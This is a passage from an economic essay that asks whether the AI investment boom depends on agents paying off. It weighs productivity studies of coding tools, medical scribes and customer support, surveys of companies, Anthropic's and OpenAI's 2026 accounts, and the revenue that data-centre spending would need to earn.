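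Programmers themselves report much larger gains. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the typical respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. When METR asked about the value of their work instead, the typical answers fell to between 1.4 and 2 times. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour that would otherwise take a day, but would never have spent a day on it.

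Even the lower figures may be too high. Respondents recalled that AI was already making their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was finding that AI slowed work down. METR's own staff, who knew about that trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated.

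AI coding tools also speed up only part of a programmer's job. Suppose coding takes 30% of her week and AI makes it three times as fast. Coding then takes 10% of a week, so she can finish her usual work in 80% of a week, or do 25% more work in a full week. If reviewing her colleagues' AI-written code raises that 80% to 90%, the gain drops to 11%.

Code review does seem to be taking longer. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, the software company Faros studied activity records for 22,000 developers in May 2026. Individual developers were producing more, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than output. Faros sells tools for tracking these measures, and its data can't show how much of the increase AI caused.

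### Doctors' notes and customer support

Other professions also have trouble judging what AI saves them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) compares expectations with results in programming and medicine and finds that buyers usually expected too much. Lobentanzer recommends his own planning method in the review, but other people ran the trials he cites.

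Most of the tools in his review are not agents, even by his own definition. An AI scribe listens to a medical appointment and drafts a note for the doctor to correct. The customer-support tool he discusses only suggests replies. His review is therefore good evidence of what buyers expect from AI, but weak evidence about agents that work alone, which could save more time or make more serious mistakes.

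Microsoft said its AI scribe, DAX Copilot, saved doctors an average of five minutes per appointment. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) randomly assigned 238 doctors to use DAX, a rival scribe called Nabla, or neither for two months. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports that Nabla cut the time doctors spent writing notes by 9.5% compared with the control group, while DAX made no clear difference.

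UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that doctors with Nabla spent 41 seconds less on each note than before. Doctors without a scribe also got 18 seconds faster, which leaves a saving of 23 seconds. Doctors used Nabla in only 29.5% of appointments, so if the whole saving came from those, it was about 78 seconds each time. Notes had previously taken about four and a half minutes to write, so Microsoft's five-minute saving must have included other work or come from doctors who wrote much longer notes.

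Some later results are better. A second randomised trial found a saving of about 22 minutes a day, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. A study of more than 1,800 scribe users at five institutions found a saving of 16 minutes a day. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, most doctors said they saved hours each week, but computer records showed an average of 13.6 minutes a day, or a little over an hour in a five-day week, and that average covered only the heavier users.

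Hospitals earn little from the time saved. In the study of five institutions, clinicians with a scribe saw half a patient more each week and brought in $167 more a month, or about $2,000 a year, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*. A hospital that pays more than that for each clinician's scribe needs another reason to buy it. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gain of about $3,044 a year per doctor at another Californian hospital system. However, those doctors chose whether to use a scribe, and some of the extra income may have come from billing more for the same care.

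Lower burnout may well be another reason to buy AI scribes. In the UCLA trial, doctors with either scribe scored about 7% better on burnout than those without one. If fewer doctors leave as a result, a hospital could recover the cost of the scribes even without saving any time, but the trial was too short to show this.

Customer support has the clearest gains. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 support workers at a large software company as it introduced an assistant that suggested replies. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and the least skilled and experienced improved by about 30%. Workers with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as those with more than six months' experience who didn't. The best workers hardly got any faster, and the quality of their work fell slightly.

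A 15% gain lets a company handle the same number of problems with about 13% fewer hours (1 − 1/1.15). For a team that costs $1 million a year, the assistant is worth at most about $130,000 a year, plus whatever the company saves because fewer workers quit. To charge more than that, a seller has to replace workers, as Klarna's agent did.

Gains in average speed and customer ratings can also hide problems. At the Chinese shopping company Alibaba, researchers randomly gave some support workers an assistant that diagnosed problems and proposed solutions. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that these workers finished chats sooner and got better ratings from customers, but customers were just as likely to come back within three days with the same problem. Among workers who had previously had the best ratings, the assistant led to lower ratings and more repeat contacts,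 perhaps because they spent longer away from each chat while handling several at once.

### Where the 95% figure comes from

Critics of AI often cite *The GenAI Divide* as proof that 95% of companies' AI pilots fail. Aditya Challapally and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's (MIT) NANDA project published the report in the summer of 2025. The usual wording of the claim comes from the headline of Estrada's (2025) *MIT report*, which said that 95% of generative AI pilots at companies were failing. Investors sold technology shares the week the headline appeared, although Fortune (2025) pointed out that the report did not quite say what they thought it did.

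The figure comes from a chart that shows how many organisations reached each stage.

| Kind of tool | Investigated it | Ran a pilot | Implemented it successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbots such as ChatGPT | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Tools for a particular task | 60% | 20% | 5% |

The 5% is a share of all the organisations, including the 80% that never piloted a task-specific tool. A quarter of the organisations that did pilot one succeeded (5/20), compared with four in five of those that tried a general chatbot. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) makes this objection and credits an earlier critic, Werbach, for pointing out that the report does not support a 95% failure rate.

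The report counted a task-specific tool as a success if users or executives said it had made a marked and lasting difference to productivity or profit. A tool that saved a little money would not count, nor would one whose benefits nobody had tried to measure. Yet the report's summary says that 95% of organisations were getting no return at all, which is a much stronger claim than saying that 5% reported a marked return.

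The sample was also small. The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, collected 153 survey responses from senior leaders at conferences, and reviewed about 300 AI projects that companies had made public. Estrada's article instead lists 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees. If the 5% came from the interviews, it represents two or three organisations. The researchers called their figures only "directionally accurate".

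The NANDA report blamed the failures mainly on tools that did not remember or learn from what users told them, and recommended agents that could. The NANDA project develops technology for networks of agents, so it had an interest in that conclusion. The report found that employees at more than 90% of the companies used personal chatbots for work, while only 40% of the companies had bought a subscription. It did not count any time those employees saved as a success.

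The number spread anyway. *The $40 Billion Infrastructure Gap*, an article about managing AI in companies, called the report "the most rigorous assessment of enterprise AI adoption to date". The report does show that few of the companies its researchers spoke to had got much out of specialised AI tools by mid-2025. That is believable, but we can't tell from it how many pilots fail.

### What company surveys found

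A far better survey reached a similar conclusion about profits and productivity a few months later. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) questioned executives at nearly 6,000 companies in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks helped run most of the surveys and recruited companies to match each country's economy. About 69% of the companies used AI, but 89% of the executives said it had not changed sales per employee over the previous three years.

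The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. They expected it to do much more over the next three years, raising productivity by an average of 1.4%, or 2.25% in the United States. Such gains would be welcome after years of slow growth, but they are far smaller than those promised by companies selling agents.

Even the share of companies using AI is uncertain. In December 2025 the US Census Bureau estimated from its survey that 18% of American businesses used AI. Yotzov and colleagues found that published estimates differ by more than a factor of ten, largely because researchers ask different questions of different kinds of companies.

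*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports more positive answers from another survey, of 734 American executives. They said on average that AI had raised labour productivity by 1.8% in 2025 and would raise it by 3.0% in 2026. This is hard to reconcile with the 89% who noticed nothing. If the other 11% of companies accounted for the whole 1.8%, they would have gained about 16% on average. The sample probably explains part of the difference, because some of the executives were Duke University graduates working in finance and technology (Richmond Fed, *How Might AI Change the Workplace?*, 2026).

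Baslandze and colleagues also found that executives perceived larger productivity gains than were measured. They think this is probably because revenue takes time to arrive. But the executives may also be mistaken, as were the programmers in METR's first trial, who perceived gains that did not exist.

Most companies have spent very little on AI. According to the *AI Survey Appendix*, the typical company in this survey had 118 employees and planned to invest $35,000 in AI in 2026, or roughly $300 per employee. If an employee costs $70,000 a year, AI would pay for itself by raising her output by less than half a percent. A company can easily keep paying that much without being able to show a benefit. The average planned investment was $8.3 million because a few very large companies spend far more than the rest.

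Information about abandoned projects is poorer. Early in 2025, S&P Global Market Intelligence found that 42% of companies had dropped most of their AI projects before they went into use, up from 17% a year earlier. As with the cancellations Gartner forecast, the rise may only mean that companies were trying more projects. McKinsey's survey of November 2025 found that 39% of organisations reported some effect on operating profit, many more than the 5% in the MIT report. However, McKinsey sells advice on AI, and its survey counted any effect, however small.

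These surveys all cover the period before the strongest agents existed. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, for instance, came out after the four-country survey had finished. The results therefore don't measure what companies gained from agents in 2026, but they suggest that three years of chatbots and early agents had changed most companies very little.

National productivity statistics can't settle the question either. A gain of 1.4% over three years is less than half a percentage point a year, and productivity growth often varies by more than that for reasons unrelated to AI.

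### The productivity J-curve

Companies may have to get less productive before AI makes them more productive. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain how this could happen with any technology useful across the whole economy. To benefit from it, companies must redesign procedures, train people and organise their data. That work has lasting value, but accountants mostly record it as a cost, and national statistics leave most of it out of output.

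Suppose a company's 100 employees sell $10 million of services a year. Ten of them then spend a year reorganising the company around AI instead of doing their normal work. Sales fall to $9 million, so measured productivity, or sales per employee, falls by 10%. But if the new procedures are worth $1 million, the company has produced as much as before. Two years later the same 100 employees sell $11.5 million, and measured productivity is 15% higher than at the start. That overstates the improvement, because some of the extra sales are a return on the $1 million invested in the new procedures. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then rises, roughly in the shape of a J.

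For the whole economy, the error in measured productivity growth is roughly

true growth − measured growth ≈ (i × growth of I) − (k × growth of K)

Official figures understate productivity growth early on, when hidden investment is growing quickly and the capital built up from past hidden investment is still small. If hidden investment is 2% of output and grows by 50% in a year, while that capital earns 1% of output and grows by 20%, the figures understate growth by 0.8 percentage points (2% × 50% minus 1% × 20%). Later, hidden investment stops growing but the capital is large, so the figures overstate growth. If the capital then earns 4% of output and grows by 10%, they overstate it by 0.4 points.

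Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson applied this to computers and software. They calculated that by the end of 2017 US productivity was 15.9% higher than the official figures showed. Nobody can observe hidden investment directly, so they inferred it from share prices. They assumed that investors who value a company far above its recorded assets must be paying for assets that the accounts omit. This method would be little help in deciding whether AI is a bubble, because it would count any overpricing as hidden investment.

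The theory also does not imply that the investment will succeed. If the new procedures in the example had been worthless, the company's accounts would have shown the same 10% fall in the first year. A fall in productivity is therefore not evidence that a rise is coming.

Most companies are also probably not on the J-curve yet. Baslandze and colleagues describe AI adoption as "widespread but shallow", and say that companies mostly just buy subscriptions. A company that spends $300 per employee on subscriptions but doesn't change its procedures has made very little of the hidden investment that is supposed to produce gains later. Those gains might still come, but the company would have to make that investment first.

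### The case for slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who also worked on the Princeton study of agents' reliability, expect that expensive part to take decades. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish four stages: inventing better AI methods, developing products, first using those products, and spreading them through the economy. Invention can happen quickly, but the spread depends on how fast people, companies and laws change.

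AI has been compared with electricity. In early factories, one steam engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Owners who replaced the engine with a large electric motor gained little. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. That change required new buildings and differently trained workers, and took about forty years.

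Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slowest progress where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a program that many US hospitals bought from the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported accuracy scores of 0.76 to 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Lobentanzer cites an independent test on 38,455 hospital stays in which the program scored 0.63 and missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. One of the program's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it sometimes warned of sepsis that a doctor already suspected. After such a failure, it would be sensible for a hospital to test the next product for a long time before relying on it.

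One weakness of the comparison with electricity is that nobody needs a new building to use an agent. Workers already have computers, and software companies can add agents to programs their customers use every day. Programmers have also adopted agents quickly. Within months of its first trial, METR was struggling to find developers who would work without AI half the time, even for pay.

But programming already suited agents unusually well. The UCLA doctors used their scribe in only about a third of appointments, even though it was easy to learn and required few other changes. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about hospitals and other work where someone is held responsible for mistakes, but they may be much too cautious about offices where an error costs a few dollars.

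### Telling delayed gains from absent ones

Someone who believes the gains from AI will come later can dismiss any disappointing survey as too early. To avoid this, believers have to say in advance which companies should benefit first, and by when.

If AI's gains are only delayed, companies that reorganised their work in 2024 should by now be doing better than similar companies that reorganised in 2026, and both should be ahead of companies that only bought subscriptions. If there are no gains to come, the earlier start will have made no difference. Well-run companies tend to adopt new technology early, so a simple comparison would overstate AI's benefits. A large company could get a more reliable answer by randomly choosing which offices to reorganise first, then tracking sales, costs and errors in all of them for two or three years. Most trials so far lasted only months and tested a tool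 without any reorganisation, so they could not have detected a J-curve, in which productivity dips before it rises.

Renewals would also be useful evidence, especially after sellers raise prices. A company that pays $300 per employee may renew out of habit or because its competitors do, but one that pays $10,000 per employee, has measured its costs, and renews for more employees has probably found a real benefit. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed have also made a forecast that can be checked. If most of them still see no effect on productivity at the end of 2028, after three more years of much better models, a delay in the benefits will be a poor explanation.

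Employees' opinions should count for much less, because programmers and doctors misjudged their own time so badly. Employees can also underestimate the time AI saves them, as the developers in the Copilot trial did.

Investors can lose money even if every promised gain eventually arrives. Suppose a company spends $100 billion on chips that last five years and expects them to bring in $30 billion a year after running costs. At a required return of 10%, that income is worth about $114 billion today, so the investment makes sense. If customers take a year longer than expected to reorganise, and the chips earn nothing until then, the company gets only four years of income, worth about $86 billion. With a three-year delay, it gets two years of income, worth about $39 billion, and loses most of its money. After that, customers will run their agents on newer chips.

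Most buyers can wait, because they have spent little and can cancel. But a company that has borrowed to buy chips has to make its loan payments whether or not its customers are ready.

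## How much of the boom depends on agents paying off

The fourth premise of the bubble argument is that today's prices and commitments make sense only if agents deliver. A company that borrows to buy chips can repay its lenders only if someone rents the chips, and for many data centres the renter is an AI laboratory. Since October 2026 outsiders have been able to check much of this for Anthropic, which had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public. OpenAI has not published its accounts, so its figures come from leaks and press reports.

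### Anthropic's accounts

In 2025 Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold to nearly $4.6 billion, and the company made an operating loss of more than $8 billion. 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* takes these figures from a Reuters report on a draft of the prospectus. In 2026 revenue grew even faster, and the company began to cover its costs.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Adjusted operating result |
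|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | about −$0.6 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $2.2 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $2.5 billion |

The adjusted result leaves out pay in shares and charitable donations. Pay in shares is a real cost to shareholders, so this measure makes Anthropic's results look better than they are. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that with these costs included, Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*, puts the third-quarter loss at $536 million. Either way, Anthropic would have made a profit without a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching its employees' donations.

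The much larger losses in the headlines are a poor measure of the business. Anthropic lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but $94 billion of that was an accounting charge, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic had raised money with convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. When the company's value rises, the notes are worth more, and accounting rules require Anthropic to record the increase as a loss. The charge uses no cash and grows as investors become more optimistic. The same kind of charge made up $34 billion of the $42 billion loss in 2025, according to Dina's *'We must pay Google the difference'* (2026).

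Anthropic generated $3.93 billion in cash from its operations in the first half of 2026 and spent $482 million on equipment, which left about $3.45 billion, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). So during those six months, its customers paid for its computing, and it did not need investors' money to keep going.

Most of that computing went to developing future models rather than serving customers. In the same half-year, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on running its models for customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure to research and develop future models, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. If Anthropic could stop developing new models, it would be extremely profitable. But if Marcus is right that no laboratory has a lasting advantage over its rivals, customers would then soon leave for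 a better model elsewhere, so the research is a cost of keeping them.

### How much of the revenue comes from agents

Agents' share of this revenue can only be estimated roughly. In February 2026 Anthropic put the annualised revenue of its coding agent, Claude Code, at more than $2.5 billion, about 18% of its $14 billion total. That leaves out revenue from companies such as Cognition that build their own agents on Anthropic's models. A high estimate is about 80%, the share of revenue in the first half of 2026 that came from businesses that pay by use, but some of them were running chatbots or sorting documents.

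Other evidence suggests that the share is well above 18%. By April, agents accounted for about half of the tokens sold through OpenRouter, and an agent working for an hour uses far more tokens than a person typing questions. The money also seems to come mainly from programming. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that office workers who use Claude's business version for anything except code spend less than $75 a month on average. A reasonable guess is that more than half of Anthropic's revenue depends on agents, and that most of those agents write code. This guess will get harder to improve, because Anthropic began merging its office agent, Cowork, with its chatbot in September.

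The fourth premise is largely true for Anthropic, but the coding agents it depends on today are the agents that have worked best. To show that the company is in trouble, a critic has to argue that coding agents will lose customers or that its valuation depends on agents succeeding at other kinds of work.

Anthropic could lose customers quickly. Two unnamed customers each provided 12% of its revenue in 2025, and most large customers had no long-term contract. It also made 47% of that year's sales through the cloud platforms of Amazon and Google, which invest in Anthropic, supply its computing and compete with it. Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of each dollar of those sales. By Tully's account, 11,900 businesses now each bring Anthropic more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025. But in June 2026 its customers had committed to a total of only about $10.8 billion of future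 purchases, less than one quarter's revenue.

### What Anthropic has promised and what its shares assume

Anthropic's own commitments are about 80 times as large. By the end of September it had promised to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing. Google and Broadcom account for nearly a third of this, and Deutscher reports that the deals with Amazon, Oracle and SpaceX are worth more than $100 billion each. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in expected payments.

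Tully examined seven Anthropic contracts worth $630 billion and found that 70% of their value, or $441 billion, is non-cancellable. Anthropic has to pay that money whether or not it uses the capacity. It wrote in its prospectus that to meet its commitments, "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

Anthropic has to pay only $70 billion of the $895 billion in the next 12 months. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and its share sale brought in about $79 billion more. Together that would cover more than three years of payments at $70 billion a year, even if the company kept nothing from its sales. But the payments should rise. The $895 billion averages $90 billion a year if spread over ten years, or $128 billion if spread over seven. Anthropic's total revenue was running at $68 billion a year in the third quarter.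 Disappointing agents are therefore unlikely to stop Anthropic paying its bills in 2027, but if sales stopped growing, it could be in serious trouble before the end of the decade.

Anthropic sold its shares on 18 November at $83 each, above the range of $70 to $78 in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the day before. The sale raised a record $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*). Three weeks earlier people had expected a valuation between $1.8 trillion and $2 trillion, so investors had become a little more cautious. The shares closed their first day at $97.17 (Inquisitr, 2026, *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation*), which made the company worth about $1.76 trillion. Will Hobbs, the chief investment officer of the wealth manager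 Brooks Macdonald, told Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, that the price was too high given how little anyone knows about moats and the size of the market.

At $1.5 trillion, Anthropic was worth about 22 times its annualised third-quarter revenue, down from 27 times in February, but investors still have to assume a great deal of growth. When the company was worth $965 billion, PitchBook (2026) estimated that to justify the price it needed $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030 and had to keep 40% to 50% of it after the cost of serving customers. Anthropic kept about 85% in the first half of 2026, by its own split of costs between serving customers and research, so the doubt is about whether it can earn enough revenue. If the revenue it needs rises in proportion to the price, a $1.5 trillion valuation requires about $540 billion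 to $700 billion in 2030.

To get there, Anthropic would have to grow by roughly 70% to 80% a year for four years. That is about 15% a quarter, and it grew 47% in its "slow" third quarter. But that much revenue would be hard to earn from programming alone. If the world has 30 million professional programmers, their employers would have to pay Anthropic about $18,000 a year for each of them, and would presumably be paying its rivals too. In many countries, $18,000 is a large part of a programmer's salary. Agents could create demand for software that nobody would have paid a person to write. If they don't, the share price depends on agents doing well at the office work where they have mostly fallen short so far and where typical users spend less than $900 a year.

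### OpenAI's flat sales

*Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that OpenAI's 2025 accounts became public when Zitron obtained them and the *Financial Times* verified them. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, for an operating loss of $20.92 billion. It paid nearly half of those costs to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing.

Sales then grew quickly, though less than people thought. OpenAI's revenue rose 50% between the second and third quarters, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). In October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put annualised revenue at $50 billion. On 4 December *The Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the figure was still about $50 billion at the end of November. That was almost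 20% below OpenAI's plan, which implies a target of about $62 billion. The sources mostly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest model, and said that customers had not increased their spending.

Weak agents could explain the flat spending at OpenAI. Customers should give an agent more work as they find it can do more, so flat spending may mean that they have run out of tasks they trust it with. But spending at OpenAI would also be flat if customers were giving the additional work to a competitor, and the previous quarter suggests that they do switch. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter partly to users who disliked several of its models and were impressed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In the autumn, GPT-6.2 disappointed people, while Anthropic released a strong new model. Anthropic's shares rose on the day that OpenAI's troubles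 became known.

Revenue may also have flattened for more ordinary reasons. OpenAI earned most of its 2025 revenue from ChatGPT subscriptions, and most people who want a paid chatbot may already have one. Prices are also falling. Anthropic lost about $600 million of revenue to lower prices and discounts between the second and third quarters, and OpenAI faces the same competition. Annualised revenue is also partly a projection from recent use, so two flat months are weak evidence of a trend.

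Competition looks like the best explanation so far, and Anthropic's fourth-quarter results will be a good test of it. If they show fast growth, demand for agents is still growing and OpenAI has been losing business to competitors. If Anthropic's growth has stalled too, the critics' explanation becomes much more likely.

For investors in OpenAI, the cause may not matter much. Landymore reports an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the latest quarter. Revenue of $50 billion a year is $12.5 billion a quarter, so OpenAI was spending more than two dollars for every dollar it earned. Its cloud suppliers still expect the $718 billion it has promised them. Landymore also cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI was having trouble raising $20 billion from investors. OpenAI needs outsiders to stay confident enough in its future to keep funding it, while Anthropic could get through a bad year for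 agents on its own cash.

OpenAI has other plans for making money. In its reply, also covered in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026), it pointed to its advertising and cybersecurity businesses. Advertisements next to a chatbot's answers earn money even if agents fail. If advertising grew large enough, OpenAI could still pay its suppliers without successful agents, but it would have to become one of the world's largest advertising companies within a few years.

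### What the cloud companies spend, and on what

The largest technology companies started from a much stronger position. The table shows their 2025 results and the capital spending they planned for 2026 when they reported those results.

| Company | Capital spending, 2025 | Free cash flow, 2025 | Planned capital spending, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $128 billion | $11 billion | about $200 billion |
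| Alphabet | $91 billion | $73 billion | $175–185 billion |
| Meta | $72 billion | $44 billion | $115–135 billion |

The three companies' operations brought in about $420 billion in 2025, before capital spending. They planned about $505 billion of capital spending for 2026, so even if that amount from operations grew by 20%, they would have nothing left for dividends or share buybacks. They had already begun to borrow. Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025, and Alphabet sold a 100-year bond in February 2026. These companies can afford large debts, but they no longer fund the whole boom from spare cash.

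The companies do not break down their spending by product, so they do not disclose how much of it is for agents. In a sense they could not, because the same chip can run a coding agent, rank advertisements and train a model at different times of the day. Meta has no large cloud business, so most of its spending has to pay off through better advertisements and its own apps. Alphabet uses its chips for search, YouTube and advertising as well as for cloud customers.

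Microsoft and Oracle depend more on agents, though indirectly. Most of Microsoft's AI revenue comes from OpenAI, which uses the computing both to serve customers and to train new models. Training is the hardest part to classify. Anthropic spent four times as much on research and future models as on serving customers, far more than today's chatbots would need. The laboratories spend this much because they expect future models to do far more work than current ones. By that reasoning, most of their computing spending is a bet on agents, even though only a small part of it runs agents that customers have bought.

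### What $1 trillion of equipment has to earn

One can leave the products aside and ask how much money the equipment must bring in. If a company invests I, the equipment lasts n years, and the company wants a yearly return r, it has to earn

A = I × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

in each of those years, after running costs. This is also how a bank calculates the payments on a mortgage. For $1 trillion of equipment that lasts five years and a return of 12%, A is about $277 billion. If electricity, staff and other running costs take half of revenue, the owners need about $555 billion of revenue a year.

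| Equipment lasts | 30% of revenue left | 50% left | 70% left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $1,388 billion | $833 billion | $595 billion |
| 5 years | $925 billion | $555 billion | $396 billion |
| 7 years | $730 billion | $438 billion | $313 billion |

The answers in the table vary by more than a factor of four, and nobody knows which is right. Chips from 2026 may still work in 2033, but customers may not want to rent them if new ones do the same job with a fifth of the electricity. Competition could also push the share of revenue left after running costs well below half.

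Buildings and power connections last much longer than chips. Tully puts chips and other equipment at about 80% of a data centre's cost. If the other 20% lasts 20 years, the required revenue falls only slightly, from $555 billion to about $497 billion.

The 12% return matters more. The owners would need $400 billion of revenue a year just to get their money back, with no return. If revenue came to $450 billion, a company like Alphabet would have made a poor investment and its shares might fall, but it would survive. A neocloud that had borrowed most of the money at 10% could not pay its lenders.

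Anthropic and OpenAI together had revenue of about $118 billion a year in the autumn of 2026, around a fifth of the $555 billion a year that data-centre owners need to support $1 trillion of spending. The comparison is imperfect because the owners also earn money from other customers and their own products, but receive only the part of the two companies' revenue that is spent on computing. The industry spends about $1 trillion in a single year. If it keeps doing so, after five years the owners will need revenue from five years' worth of equipment at once, or about $2.8 trillion a year.

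### Gartner's missing $5 trillion

In October Gartner (2026) calculated that AI data centre owners across the industry need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their announced spending and financing costs and earn a 12% return. It expects them to get at most $3.6 trillion. If they keep spending at the current pace, Gartner thinks they may have to write down more than $3.5 trillion of that spending by the end of 2030, which means recording in their accounts that the equipment will never earn back its cost. *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026) gives the spending behind the estimate as $7.5 trillion from 2025 to 2030, including nearly $1 trillion in 2026 and almost $2 trillion in 2030.

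The payback formula gives a similar answer without expecting equipment bought in 2030 to pay for itself by then, which would be unreasonable because it will earn nearly all its revenue later. Suppose spending rises steadily from $1.1 trillion in 2027 to $1.9 trillion in 2030, and each year's equipment starts earning the following year. If the equipment lasts five years and half of revenue is left after running costs, the owners need about $7.9 trillion in revenue by the end of 2030. If it lasts seven years and 70% is left, they need $4.4 trillion. Even that is more than the $3.6 trillion Gartner expects, so the gap does not come from one harsh assumption about costs.

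Gartner's revenue forecast is easier to question because the published numbers are hard to reconcile. Hong reports that Gartner expects total AI revenue of $4.4 trillion by 2030 and thinks at most 30% of it will count towards the investment, but 30% of $4.4 trillion is $1.3 trillion, not $3.6 trillion. *AI infrastructure spending* (Dina, 2026) reports that Gartner expects less than half of AI revenue to go to companies that own significant infrastructure, which does not lead to $3.6 trillion either. The $4.4 trillion and $3.6 trillion totals may measure different things, but nobody outside Gartner can check the most important figure without knowing what each includes.

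The forecast also seems to count only what people pay for AI products. If better models help Meta sell more advertising, that income would appear as advertising revenue. If Amazon saves money by using agents in its own offices, the savings would not appear as revenue at all. Such gains are probably large for a few companies and close to zero for the neoclouds.

Finally, Gartner describes what would happen if the companies kept to their plans. If sales disappointed in 2027, the companies would be unlikely to still spend $2 trillion in 2030. They would cut back, and the write-downs would be smaller than $3.5 trillion. But a large cut in AI investment would itself meet half the definition of a bust.

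### The optimists' reply

Optimists answer that such forecasts have been far too low. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 12 times that of a year earlier. If the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI only doubled each year from $118 billion, the two companies would take in about $3.5 trillion from 2027 to 2030, nearly as much as Gartner expects all data-centre owners to receive from all their customers.

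However, doubling gets harder as companies grow. On that path the two laboratories would have revenue of about $1.9 trillion in 2030, so each would have to sell more than Amazon or Walmart does today. The laboratories would also keep part of the money. Anthropic spent 48 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing in the second quarter, and at that rate the data-centre owners would get about $1.7 trillion of the $3.5 trillion. To take in $8.5 trillion in those four years, the laboratories would have to grow by about 160% a year and reach revenue of roughly 4% of the world economy. Agents might produce that much if they did a large share of all office work, but they could hardly do so by only writing code.

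The other part of the reply is that computing is scarce. Anthropic misjudged demand in the third quarter and recorded a $5 billion cost for capacity it had to buy at short notice. It says such capacity costs significantly more than capacity under its long contracts. If the industry had overbuilt, Anthropic should have found cheap, idle computing. It also earns more for each dollar it spends on computing, up from less than 70 cents at the end of 2025 to $2.08 by the second quarter of 2026.

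The shortage is good evidence that equipment already in place will be used in 2027, but weaker evidence of customer demand, because the laboratories use so much computing for research. If Anthropic's split is typical, four fifths of the computing a laboratory rents depends on its own expectations of future sales. Those expectations could change much faster than the habits of the programmers who use its agents. Anthropic would also need fewer chips for the same work if models kept getting more efficient. It says that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40%, so customers would have to give it two thirds more tasks to spend as much as they did on the previous model.

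So far they have done that and more. The fourth premise is closest to the truth for OpenAI, for Anthropic's share price and for companies that borrowed to serve them. It is weakest for Meta and Alphabet, which could lose a lot of money on AI and remain very profitable. Gartner expects companies' survival to depend on this difference. According to Dina, it predicts that by 2030 more than 80% of neoclouds will no longer be independent companies.

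## What could make the boom collapse

The last premise of the bubble argument is that prices and investment will collapse when agents fall short. Models and agents have already fallen short in public several times, and investment kept growing. GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, Klarna went back to hiring, and OpenAI gave up on taking payments inside ChatGPT. A disappointment can end the boom only if it makes somebody stop paying and the companies that relied on that money then stop building. More expensive credit, cheap rival models or too many data centres could start the same sequence even if agents worked well.

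### From a first shock to fewer data centres

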